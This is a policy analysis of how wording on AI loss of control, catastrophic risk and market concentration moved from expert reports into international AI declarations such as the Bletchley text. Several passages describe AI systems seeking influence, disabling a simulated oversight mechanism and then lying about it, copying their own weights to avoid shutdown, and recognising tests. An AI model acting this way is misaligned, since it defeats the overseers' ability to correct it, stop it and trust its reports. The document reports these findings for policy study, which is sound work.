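# Which AI Risk Language Survives from Expert Drafts to Adopted International Declarations

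## How an international AI declaration is drafted, negotiated and adopted

An international declaration on AI is a written statement of what governments jointly think about the technology and what they intend to do about it. Between October 2023 and February 2026, governments adopted six prominent sets of these texts, none of which is a treaty. Four came out of summits, at Bletchley Park in England and in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, produced another through its Hiroshima process, and the United Nations produced the Global Digital Compact.

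In the same years, scientists and appointed advisers also wrote about AI, often more bluntly. Some warned that people could lose control of AI systems, that AI could cause a catastrophe, or that a few companies would end up holding the technology. Whether those warnings appeared in the declarations depended partly on who wrote the first draft and who could object to it.

| Text and date | Host or forum | Endorsers | Legal status | Public drafts |
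|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Non-binding | One pre-summit draft |
| Hiroshima principles and code of conduct, October 2023 | G7 | Seven governments and the EU | Non-binding | Draft guiding principles |
| Seoul texts, May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | Non-binding | EU records give dates of drafts |
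| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | UN General Assembly | No list of signatories; the Assembly has 193 members | Recommendation to states | Zero draft and three revisions |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | France | 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Non-binding | Leaked draft of 30 January 2025 |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | India | 91 countries and organizations | Non-binding | Revised draft of 10 February 2026 |

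Endorser counts for summit texts change because a host can keep the list open after the summit. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) records that New Zealand signed almost a year after the event. The Seoul summit produced separate lists for leaders and ministers, as the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) shows. For Paris, The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reported 58 countries at the summit itself, while Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* counted 63 signatories, including the EU and the African Union Commission. India's IT ministry counted 88 endorsers of the New Delhi text on 21 February 2026 and then added Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala, according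 to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

### The path of a text

The Global Digital Compact has the fullest public record of the six, so its steps are the easiest to follow. It began with expert and public input. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* lists a public consultation that ran until April 2023, eight thematic sessions that spring (one of them on AI), and a policy brief from the UN Secretary-General in May. In the following sections, "expert text" means material of this kind, specifically a report or statement by scientists or appointed advisers that governments have not negotiated line by line. In February 2024 the co-facilitators, the two ambassadors who ran the talks, circulated a list of possible elements. They added that these "do not constitute specific language proposals", so governments did not yet have draft wording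 to negotiate.

Those came on 1 April 2024 with the zero draft, the first full text that a host or facilitator gives to the negotiating governments. Milambo and Eneström (2024), the ambassadors of Zambia and Sweden, wrote in their covering letter that it drew on oral and written inputs from the consultations. They chose what to draw on, and anything in the expert reports that they left out would return only if a government proposed it.

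Governments then sent written comments on the zero draft and explained them at a first reading on 2 and 3 May. The co-facilitators worked the comments into a revised draft, Rev.1, and sent it out on 15 May with a letter from the United Nations (2024) describing the exchange. Rev.2 and Rev.3 followed.

In UN practice, a reading is a passage-by-passage review of the whole text. The United Nations guide *Drafting Resolutions* explains that if nobody proposes a change to a passage, the committee treats it as provisionally agreed. If delegates cannot settle an amendment in reasonable time, the chair puts the disputed words in square brackets and moves on. At the second reading, the committee discusses only the bracketed text, and a strong convention discourages delegates from reopening the rest. A risk term that gets through the first reading without brackets is therefore fairly safe, while supporters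 of a bracketed term have to defend it each time the committee returns to it. Facilitators may also circulate compilation texts, which name the delegation behind each proposed addition or deletion. These can show which delegation proposed deleting a phrase, which a clean revision does not.

Towards the end of negotiations, a facilitator may use a silence procedure, under which a draft is approved unless a government objects before a deadline. The DNS Research Federation describes this as a way to ease or speed up approval. The General Assembly began using the procedure for its decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic, under a decision of 27 March 2020 that the United Nations' *Step-by-Step process for consideration of draft decisions/resolutions* (2020) explains. Rev.3 of the Compact went under silence on 12 July 2024, with a deadline of 15:00 New York time on 16 July, and governments broke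 the silence by objecting. If none had objected, it would have meant that every member state accepted the entire text, according to a release on Publicnow (2024) by ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names.

One objection is enough to stop a draft at this stage, which gives a government that strongly dislikes a phrase more power than the many that mildly favour it. But a delegation that breaks silence to object to one clause gives every other delegation a chance to raise its own complaints, so a government may well accept a phrase it dislikes to protect other phrases it wants.

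Adoption is the last step. The Compact became an annex to the Pact for the Future, the main outcome of a UN summit in September 2024. The UN's official *Global Digital Compact* page lists the zero draft, three revisions and the final text. Natorski (2025) writes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments were still negotiating amendments on the day of approval.

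Summit texts have fewer public drafting records. Most of the public dates come from EU documents, because the European Commission needs the consent of EU governments before it endorses a text on the Union's behalf. For Bletchley, the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2023) shows that the governments began their approval on 27 October 2023 and finished on 30 October, two days before the summit opened. For Seoul, the Commission showed them drafts on 8 May 2024 and revised versions on 13 May, eight days before the summit. The Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024) reports that the hosts were late in telling the EU they wanted signatures. The plan allowed final changes that did not alter the substance of EU positions.

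The Paris timetable is the most detailed. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) mentions drafts at meetings on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025, written feedback from the member states, and a final version on 4 February. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) shows that all delegations had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February, with Italy reserving its position on a single initiative for lack of detail. The Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), sent round the next day, announced only "a minor update in the title". The wording was therefore largely fixed by the time leaders arrived, but it was still undecided who would sign.

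Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the New Delhi declaration came out late on a Saturday, though it had been expected on Friday. The text in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) hardly differs from a draft of 10 February, so the delay may have been for signatures.

### Summit, United Nations and G7

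At a summit, the host country writes the text and invites others to endorse it. Industry, academics and civil society attend, but Natorski finds a clear division at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris between the governments that led the preparations and the other participants, who were invited into ad hoc roles. A country that dislikes the result can decline to endorse it, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris, so attendance is weak evidence of agreement. The Paris text, as reproduced in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), begins by mentioning participants from over 100 countries, and 61 countries endorsed it. Because countries can decline, the host can choose between keeping a contested phrase and gaining another signature, a choice that a UN facilitator does not have in the same form.

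A UN text goes to all member states. The General Assembly can adopt it by a simple or two-thirds majority, depending on the subject (United Nations, *Action Phase*), but negotiators usually aim for consensus, which means adoption without a vote. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* distinguishes consensus from unanimity, because a government can have misgivings about a paragraph and still let the text through. The drawback of seeking consensus, according to the UN's drafting guide, is that in consultations "some of the language is sacrificed in a spirit of compromise."

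A General Assembly resolution can also do more than a summit statement. UNITAR's *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020), a handbook from the UN's training institute for diplomats, explains that Assembly resolutions are recommendations to member states but a mandate for the UN Secretariat. A sentence in the Compact can therefore set UN staff to work, while the Bletchley Declaration has no comparable staff to act on it.

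Only seven governments and the EU have to agree on a G7 text, and most of them already cooperate closely on technology policy, so there are fewer objections to resolve. The Hiroshima texts also address organizations that develop advanced AI, and each jurisdiction can apply them in its own way. Other countries could associate themselves with the texts after the wording was settled. Natorski counts 54 states and the EU in the Hiroshima Friends Group, most of them outside the G7.

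### Agreed language and the weight of verbs

Negotiators usually reuse "agreed language", which is wording from an earlier adopted text, because a government that accepted a phrase last year has trouble explaining why it cannot accept it now. *The Importance of Consensus at the UN*, published by C-Fam, an advocacy group that follows UN negotiations, applies the term to resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus, roughly 80% of more than 350 resolutions a year. If a country enters a reservation on a paragraph, that paragraph no longer strictly counts as agreed.

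The convention of reusing agreed language binds nobody, and it is weaker when a phrase moves from one forum to another. The 28 countries at Bletchley accepted a reference to "catastrophic" harm, and a later summit host can remind them of it, but well over a hundred UN members never accepted it. Omissions can also set a precedent, because a negotiator who wants to keep a term out can offer an earlier declaration without it as the model.

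For requests to others, the UN drafting guide ranks "requests" as neutral, "calls upon" as stronger, "urges" as stronger still, and "demands" as the strongest and rarest. In 2001 a UN committee asked the organization's Legal Counsel whether "taking note of" a report meant agreeing with it. The Legal Counsel's reply, which UNITAR reprints, was that the phrase generally expresses neither approval nor disapproval. However, if a report proposes a course of action within existing resources and needs a decision, taking note of it without comment authorizes the action. Later that year the Assembly reaffirmed that "notes" and "takes note of" are neutral.

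No such ruling covers summit declarations, but diplomats follow the same habits when they write them. In the New Delhi text, governments "take note of" a charter on wider access to AI and describe it as "voluntary and non-binding", which acknowledges that the charter exists without promising anything. Governments that "recognize" something go a little further and accept that a statement is true or a concern is valid. "Commit" and "resolve" express an intention to act. At Bletchley, governments "resolve to support" an international network of research on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

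A commitment with a strong verb can still be weak if its object is vague. The New Delhi endorsers "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations", and it is hard to imagine conduct that would break that promise. Placement also matters, because UN drafters tolerate some vagueness in a preamble, which gives reasons, but want precision in the operative paragraphs, where the body decides something. A warning about catastrophe in a preamble commits its signatories to less than the same warning attached to a duty.

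### Three terms and four outcomes

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Declarations often paraphrase this idea. The Bletchley Declaration, for instance, refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which conveys part of the idea without using the phrase, so the comparison has to track the phrase and the idea separately. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of very large-scale harm. Existential risk is the narrower case in which humanity's survival or future is at stake, and a text can include catastrophic risk without including existential risk. Market concentration means control of AI models, chips, data or computing power by a few companies. A call for wider access to AI reflects a related concern but is not a statement about who controls these resources.

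Each new version of a text can keep, soften, move or drop a term. Suppose a zero draft contains this invented sentence: "We commit to prevent a loss of control over frontier AI, which could cause catastrophic harm."

| Outcome | In the adopted declaration | In another document |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | "We commit to prevent a loss of control over frontier AI, which could cause catastrophic harm." | Not needed |
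| Softened | "We recognize the importance of human oversight of advanced AI, which may pose serious risks." | Not needed |
| Moved | No such sentence | A summary by the host: "Several delegations warned that a loss of control over frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm." |
| Dropped | No such sentence | No such sentence |

Real edits are seldom this uniform. Negotiators might keep "loss of control" but soften "catastrophic" to "serious". They might also keep every noun but soften the commitment by replacing "commit to prevent" with "take note of concerns about". The host's summary is a natural place for language moved out of the declaration, because the host needs nobody else's consent to include it. The UK issued its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) in its own name as chair, alongside the declaration that all the endorsers had agreed.

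A term described as "dropped" may have been deleted or omitted. Negotiators delete a term when they remove it from the governments' draft. An omitted term was never in that draft, even if an expert report had used it prominently. If the invented sentence appeared in a scientists' report and the host left it out of the zero draft, no delegation struck it out, and it would be a mistake to blame a particular government for its absence.

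A government can still influence a declaration when drafters omit language. According to Natorski's account of the OECD's 2019 AI recommendation, based partly on an interview with a government representative, the chairman steered the work towards a framework that the United States would accept. Drafters who foresee an objection may leave out language that would provoke it. This influence leaves no trace in any draft, so it is very difficult to test for when comparing the causes of lost language.

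### What the drafts can and cannot show

Most drafts are secret. Governments bargain more freely when their concessions are hidden, and some insist on secrecy. Natorski notes that the Council of Europe closed the most sensitive stage of talks on its AI convention to observers because the United States did not want states' positions disclosed. Part of the comparatively open UN process was also closed. Civil society groups complained in ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) that Rev.3, unlike the earlier revisions, was still not public three days after the silence deadline. For the Paris statement, the Austrian Parliament's register entry, *Draft Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives only the titles of a draft and of Austria's written comments, not their text.

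The drafts that became public are mostly late ones. The Paris draft in Transformer's *Leaked* is dated 30 January 2025, and EU governments had already discussed drafts on 14 and 21 January. The New Delhi draft, in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is marked "revised" on its cover page. Comparing a late draft with the adopted text can show what changed in the final days or weeks, but not what earlier versions contained. For example, if "catastrophic" is missing from a draft dated 30 January, readers cannot tell from that draft whether the host never wrote it or a delegation had it removed on 21 January.

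## What the expert texts said about loss of control, catastrophe and concentration

Few early drafts of the declarations are public, so for most of them the earliest available wording on AI risk comes from expert texts. The main ones are a UK government discussion paper, a series of statements by Chinese and Western scientists, the International AI Safety Report, and the final report of a UN advisory body. The experts answered to different people and did not all worry about the same risks.

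### Who wrote them, and for whom

The UK government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper, in October 2023 to support the Bletchley summit. It fits the definition of an expert text only loosely, because the government also hosted the summit. Eight outside experts commented on the paper, including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner prominent for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist better known for doubting large claims about AI. A disclaimer states that the paper represents neither government policy nor the experts' views. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, one companion paper drew on intelligence assessments. The Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts for another. Since the UK also wrote the summit's declaration, the drafters had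 access to these arguments.

Bengio founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, without a government commission. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains the group's first statement, which has 19 signatures. It came out the day before the Bletchley summit opened. The group has since met in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In Beijing the scientists presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. People who doubt that AI is dangerous have little reason to attend such meetings, so the statements are good evidence of what worried scientists could agree on, but not of what the whole field believed.

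The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Bengio, has a broader group of authors and a government mandate. Countries at Bletchley agreed to support it, and the UK supplied part of its secretariat. An interim version appeared in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. In the full edition, Bengio (2025) thanked the UK government for agreeing that the scientists should have complete independence. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated an advisory panel, but the writers had full discretion over the content. The 96 contributors included Russell and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor, who have argued for treating AI as a normal technology.

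The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts. The United States nominated a Commerce Department official to the 2025 panel but is not on the 2026 list of nominating countries. Neither edition recommends specific policies, so both are hard to use for a negotiator who wants a commitment.

The UN Secretary-General appointed the 39-member High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. The body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024, days before the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact. Governments had already been negotiating the Compact for months, so the body's interim report of December 2023 had a better chance of influencing the wording.

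These groups overlap a good deal. Bengio reviewed the UK paper, co-founded the dialogues and chairs the Safety Report, and the other three founders of the dialogues are senior advisers to the report. The same warning appearing in several of these texts is therefore not independent confirmation.

| Expert text | Loss of control | Catastrophic risk | Market concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, October 2023 | One of three main groups of risks | "Potentially catastrophic", but contested | A factor that could worsen other risks |
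| CHAI, first dialogue, October 2023 | AI "may escape human control altogether" | "Existential risk to humanity" | Absent |
| Bengio, January 2025 | Defined, with its own section | Potentially high severity | Has its own section |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Defined in more detail | Extinction, as a possibility some experts accept | No section |

### Two ways to lose control

The UK government described two ways people could lose control of AI. In one, they gradually hand important decisions to AI because it is cheaper or works better, or because their competitors are doing the same. As the economy comes to depend on these systems, taking the decisions back becomes more expensive, and society may end up somewhere nobody chose, even if no AI system resists anyone.

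In the other scenario, AI systems work to increase their own influence. Such a system would need both a disposition to reduce human control and the ability to do so despite countermeasures. The disposition could come from a malicious person's instructions or from goals that the developers never intended. The government saw early signs of the ability in manipulation, hacking and self-replication, but judged that the systems of 2023 were too weak to pose a significant risk. It added that a catastrophe would require AI to control consequential systems, such as military or financial ones.

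The Safety Report has a narrower definition. Bengio described hypothetical scenarios in which one or more AI systems are no longer under anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition repeats that wording in its summary, but its main section on the subject defines loss of control as a situation in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The newer wording also covers cases in which people know how to regain control but could do so only by causing serious harm, for example by shutting down systems that hospitals or power grids depend on.

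Bengio and colleagues also separate "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI too much. Their section on loss of control deals with the active kind, and they discuss some scenarios similar to the passive kind under human autonomy. A promise of "human oversight" in a declaration could therefore be aimed at over-reliance, at systems that evade their overseers, or at both.

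The 2026 edition sets out three conditions for active loss of control. AI systems must have sufficient capabilities, they must tend to use those capabilities harmfully, and people must deploy them where they can do damage. The last condition depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can access and what it has permission to do. Governments can influence all of these deployment factors without settling disputes about how AI systems will behave.

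The evidence on capabilities grew between the two editions. In one laboratory study, some models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of this. In the same body of work, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to a new server. Models also became better at recognizing when they were being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring. Using research published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems of the time could not yet cause loss of control, partly because they failed on long tasks. However, the length of tasks that AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The scientific case for mentioning the risk was therefore stronger at the New Delhi meeting than at Bletchley.

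The dialogues turned the same concern into prohibitions. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Beijing meeting, states that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, or take actions to unduly increase its power. Another red line forbids systems that could consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the others. The remaining two concern weapons of mass destruction and serious cyberattacks.

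In the Shanghai statement of July 2025, scientists found that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety efforts, as quoted in *Special Edition* by Concordia AI (2025), a Beijing-based organisation whose head signed the statement. The emphasis changed again in 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarizes the London statement as mainly about people using AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, with loss of control as a further challenge.

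The UN advisory body made the more modest point that nobody currently understands AI systems well enough to control their outputs fully or predict how they will develop. A government could accept this without believing that any AI system will ever escape human control.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

The earliest statement used the strongest wording. In October 2023, the signatories at the first dialogue wrote, in the English text that CHAI published, that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese version is stronger still, because it uses a word that normally means "will" where the English has "may". Five months later in Beijing, the scientists wrote of "catastrophic or even existential risks". IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), written in Venice that September, refers to "catastrophic outcomes for all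 of humanity" and does not use "existential".

No government negotiated these statements, so the scientists changed the term themselves. The new wording may not be softer, since it still describes a catastrophe that affects everyone. The signatories differed from meeting to meeting, which may fully explain the change. The Venice statement was also more of a practical proposal. It asked governments to prepare for emergencies, require developers to show that powerful models are safe before deploying them, and fund research on checking safety claims, and none of these requests depends on the word "existential".

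The UK government was more guarded. It wrote that many experts feared a "permanent and catastrophic" loss of control, but called such a loss "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". It mentioned extinction in a footnote, quoting a 2023 statement by AI professors and the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic that reducing that risk should be a global priority.

The Safety Report also says that some experts take seriously the possibility that AI could marginalise humanity or even wipe it out, while others think such outcomes implausible. The first dialogue, by contrast, makes the claim directly, with the words "we believe". A diplomat who wanted existential risk in a declaration could cite the dialogues for the claim itself, but the Safety Report only as evidence that some experts make it.

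Catastrophe can also happen without loss of control. The Beijing and Venice statements both attribute catastrophic risk to misuse as well as to loss of control, and a terrorist could cause a catastrophe with a pathogen designed by an AI that was following instructions. Bengio reported in 2025 that one major AI company had raised its assessment of the biological risk from its best model from "low" to "medium". A declaration may therefore include the word "catastrophic" because of fears about weapons, so the word alone is not reliable evidence that governments accepted the argument about control.

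### Market concentration

The experts most worried about catastrophe said little about market concentration. The Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements do not mention it. The Oxford statement does ask governments to "rein in reckless competition", but that is closer to a complaint about too much competition than about too little.

The UK government's paper explained that training a frontier model is so expensive that small firms struggle to enter the market, and that an early lead can grow because the leader collects data from its users and can use its own AI to speed up its research. With fewer competitors, consumers would have less choice and less say over their personal data, which the government linked to manipulation, surveillance and an erosion of democratic norms. It also warned that companies racing each other may spend too little on safety. More competitors would weaken the dominant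 firms but could intensify the race. The government did not try to resolve this conflict, and listed concentration among the conditions that could aggravate other risks.

The 2025 Safety Report treats concentration as a distinct risk in a section called "Market concentration and single points of failure". The problem Bengio emphasized in the summary is mostly an engineering problem. If banks and hospitals all rely on the same few AI systems, a single flaw could disrupt them all at once. Another section covers the "AI divide" between countries, which arises because a few Western countries and China do most of the research.

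The UN advisory body focused more on power. It argued that the rapid development of AI concentrates power and wealth globally, and it did not want to leave the technology to markets alone. Some governments have raised similar concerns. Concordia AI reported that China's science minister, Yin Hejun, named technological monopolies and AI divides as major challenges at a meeting of ministers in Shanghai in July 2025.

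The 2026 Safety Report drops the 2025 edition's sections on market concentration and the global research divide. Bengio and colleagues decided, after what Bengio's foreword calls extensive consultation, to focus on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. A footnote gives bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of subjects no longer covered, but does not include concentration. The foreword by India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, still lists "concentration of power" among the challenges that the 2026 edition reviews.

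Governments adopted the New Delhi declaration the same month. The timing was unfortunate for anyone who wanted it to cover concentration, because the experts had already dropped their section on the subject from the current edition. Supporters could still cite the 2025 edition.

### Whether the experts agreed

Experts disagreed about how likely loss of control is. Bengio reported three positions on the risk over the next several years: some experts considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and some thought it only modestly likely but deserving of attention because the harm could be severe. The 2026 edition attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it. The UK government had found a similar division over when human-level AI might arrive. In some surveys of machine learning researchers,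 the median respondent gave more than a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035, but the government also wrote that many researchers, perhaps most, did not expect it within twenty years.

Other critics objected to the discussion itself. The UK paper cites a 2023 essay by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who urge readers in its title to focus on AI's real harms over "End-of-Humanity Hype". On this view, time spent on a hypothetical catastrophe leaves officials less time for people whom AI is already harming. Biased systems can affect who gets a job, a loan or medical care, and researchers can measure these harms, but they can't study human extinction by experiment. The UK paper also cites Bender for doubts about whether anyone can judge how plausible such scenarios are.

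One reply is that the two sets of problems have a common cause. The UK government pointed out that a biased model is also behaving in ways its developers did not intend, so research on making AI do what people intend should help with both. Another reply is the "evidence dilemma" Bengio describes, in which governments that act early may choose measures that turn out to be useless, while those that wait for strong evidence may be unprepared or too late. People can accept this argument without thinking a catastrophe likely, as long as they think it possible and doubt that there will be much warning.

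The shared-cause reply is persuasive about laboratory research but less so about summits and reports, where time and pages are limited. The 2026 Safety Report is a fair example of what the critics feared, since it dropped bias and privacy to make room for frontier risks. The report presents this as a division of labour, because the UN's new scientific panel is meant to cover the broader subjects. This defence is reasonable as long as governments read both the report and the panel's work. There is less reason for a declaration to leave out either kind of harm, because naming another risk takes one clause.

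The experts never agreed that AI would probably escape human control or threaten human survival, so a declaration without those claims dropped no shared expert view. The Safety Report did establish that loss of control is a recognized possibility, that its likelihood is disputed and that its consequences could be extreme. A declaration that omits even this has lost part of what the experts said. On market concentration, Bengio stated as fact that a small number of companies dominate the market for general-purpose AI, though how much harm would follow remained open.

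## The Bletchley Declaration, November 2023

Two weeks before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK sent participants a draft declaration that explained the danger of losing control in much the same way as the discussion paper it was about to publish. The UK wrote that AI systems might try to gain influence at people's expense. The adopted text retained a warning of catastrophic harm but not this explanation.

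The draft is dated 16 October 2023. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023), a Bloomberg report, quoted from it three days later. The National repeated the quotations and credited Bloomberg, so the two articles count as one source. Bloomberg printed only extracts, so a phrase missing from them may still have been in the draft.

Negotiators had little time to change the wording. The draft was dated 16 October, British officials hoped to finish the text by 25 October, and EU governments began approving the declaration on 27 October. The countries agreed to it on 1 November, the first day of the summit, according to the UK government's summary as chair. The most detailed insider account comes from Matt Clifford, a technology investor who, according to TIME, led the negotiations. He answered MPs' questions a week after the summit, and the Science,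 Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records his answers.

### The draft beside the adopted text

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Adopted text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Softened |
| Rank of misuse and control | "The most significant of these risks" | "Substantial risks may arise" | Softened |
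| Scale of harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Kept |
| Source of that harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" | Softened |
| Specialised AI | "could exhibit dangerous capabilities" | "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" | Softened |
| Systems for which developers have a special responsibility | "potentially dangerous" | "potentially harmful" | Softened |
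| What developers should monitor | "potentially dangerous capabilities" | "potentially harmful capabilities" | Softened |
| How people should build and use AI | "must be designed" | "should be designed" | Softened |
| Testing | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" | Softened |

### AI systems that seek influence

According to the draft's sentence on control, AI systems may pursue aims of their own, those aims may include influence, and people may end up with less control as a result. The Safety Report later called this "active loss of control".

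The adopted sentence does not describe any action by an AI system. It refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment", where "alignment" is the researchers' word for making AI systems do what people intend. This phrase covers ordinary failures, such as an AI agent that is told to keep a company's customers happy and starts giving unauthorised refunds. It also covers an agent that copies itself to another server to avoid shutdown. The draft described only the second kind of behaviour, whereas a government could sign the adopted version with only failures like the refunds in mind.

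A later EU definition helps distinguish the draft's wording from the declaration's. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which defines loss of control as people losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and lists misalignment and power-seeking among the possible causes. The UK's draft named power-seeking as a cause and reduced human control as the result. The signatories instead named misalignment as a cause and described the result only vaguely, as "issues of control".

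The edit is defensible. "Seek" implies that software has purposes, and in 2023 many researchers doubted that AI systems had any. The UK's own discussion paper described catastrophic loss of control as hotly disputed. The adopted phrase leaves the mechanism open, and a declaration for 28 countries did not have to choose one. But readers unfamiliar with alignment research would not learn from the adopted sentence that anyone was worried about AI systems working against people.

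The UK's paper also describes another route to losing control, in which people gradually hand decisions over to AI systems. Neither wording fits this route, because each system might do exactly what its owner intends.

The draft also ranked misuse and control above the other risks of frontier AI. The adopted text calls these risks only "substantial" and says they "may" arise. Both versions give the same reason for concern, that people do not fully understand what the models can do. The signatories added that this makes the capabilities hard to predict, unless Bloomberg cut those words from its quotation of the draft.

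### "Dangerous", "must" and "clear"

The word "dangerous" appears four times in Bloomberg's extracts but not at all in the text of the declaration that the UK government published. Some of the sentences around it hardly changed, so someone probably objected to the word itself.

"Dangerous" can describe a capability that nobody has used yet. "Harmful" puts more weight on effects, and "significant" need not mean anything bad, since the ability to design new medicines is also significant. The difference matters for regulation because testing a model before release means looking for capabilities that have not yet hurt anyone.

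The change from "must" to "should" matters less than it seems. Clifford told MPs that the declaration is a communiqué and creates no formal obligations, so "must" would have bound nobody, though a later negotiator could have cited it as agreed language. Governments also kept the word elsewhere, affirming that "safety must be considered across the AI lifecycle". The adopted sentence moves "safe" from a list of four adjectives into its own phrase, "in a manner that is safe", which puts more emphasis on safety even though the instruction is weaker.

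If metrics need only be "appropriate", each government can decide what to measure and how strictly, whereas an outsider could use clear metrics to check whether a model had passed a test. The adopted text contains "appropriate" nine times, counting "context-appropriate", and several of these uses let governments differ according to national circumstances or act only where they see fit.

Some passages may have become stronger. After the line on developers' responsibility, the signatories mention safety testing and evaluations as ways to meet it. They also ask for transparency "to prevent misuse and issues of control". Neither passage is in Bloomberg's quotations, though the reporters may have left them out for length. The adopted text also has a long definition of frontier AI, covering models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Clifford said the term's meaning had been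 contentious before the talks began.

### Why "catastrophic" was easier to keep

Bloomberg reported in a headline that Sunak was pushing for the words "catastrophic harm", and the UK got them into the adopted declaration. In the same sentence, the draft's "significant" harm became "serious" harm, perhaps only because the final text used "significant" to describe AI capabilities.

The sentence covers harm that is "either deliberate or unintentional", so a government could accept it without believing that an AI system would ever escape control. When Clifford explained the declaration's catastrophic risks to MPs, his example was a terrorist using AI to build a biological weapon, which doesn't require loss of control. Bengio later pointed out that loss of control also need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

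Readers could therefore interpret the same sentence differently. On the day the declaration was published, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, saw an international consensus that future frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm if developers and governments did not make safety a priority. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day of the summit and found no consensus on what the main risks were. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he described one camp that feared extinction and another, prominently including Meta, that saw few serious downsides. He placed himself between them, with people who expect a series of separate, manageable problems.

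Martin also argued against dwelling on catastrophe. He wrote that governments once prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, and paid too little attention to the flawed software that criminals and spies were exploiting every day. This is a good reason for governments to be careful about how they divide staff and money, but a weaker reason to leave a possible catastrophe out of a declaration. Martin accepted that even the wildest optimist would want some monitoring of existential risk.

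### Phrases missing from the declaration

The phrase "loss of control" does not appear in the declaration. It may not have been in the draft either, because the UK had written "issues of control" where the phrase would most naturally go. The adopted text omits the draft's description of the danger, but there is no evidence that anyone deleted the phrase itself. The word "existential" appears in neither the adopted text nor Bloomberg's extracts.

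Participants at the summit spoke freely of loss of control and existential risk. Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, chaired one of the first day's eight roundtables, "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI". *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a collection of summaries that the UK government published as chair of the summit, reports the group's conclusions. The group thought that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule one out for future models. It suggested that governments might consider tighter restrictions, or even a pause in some frontier development.

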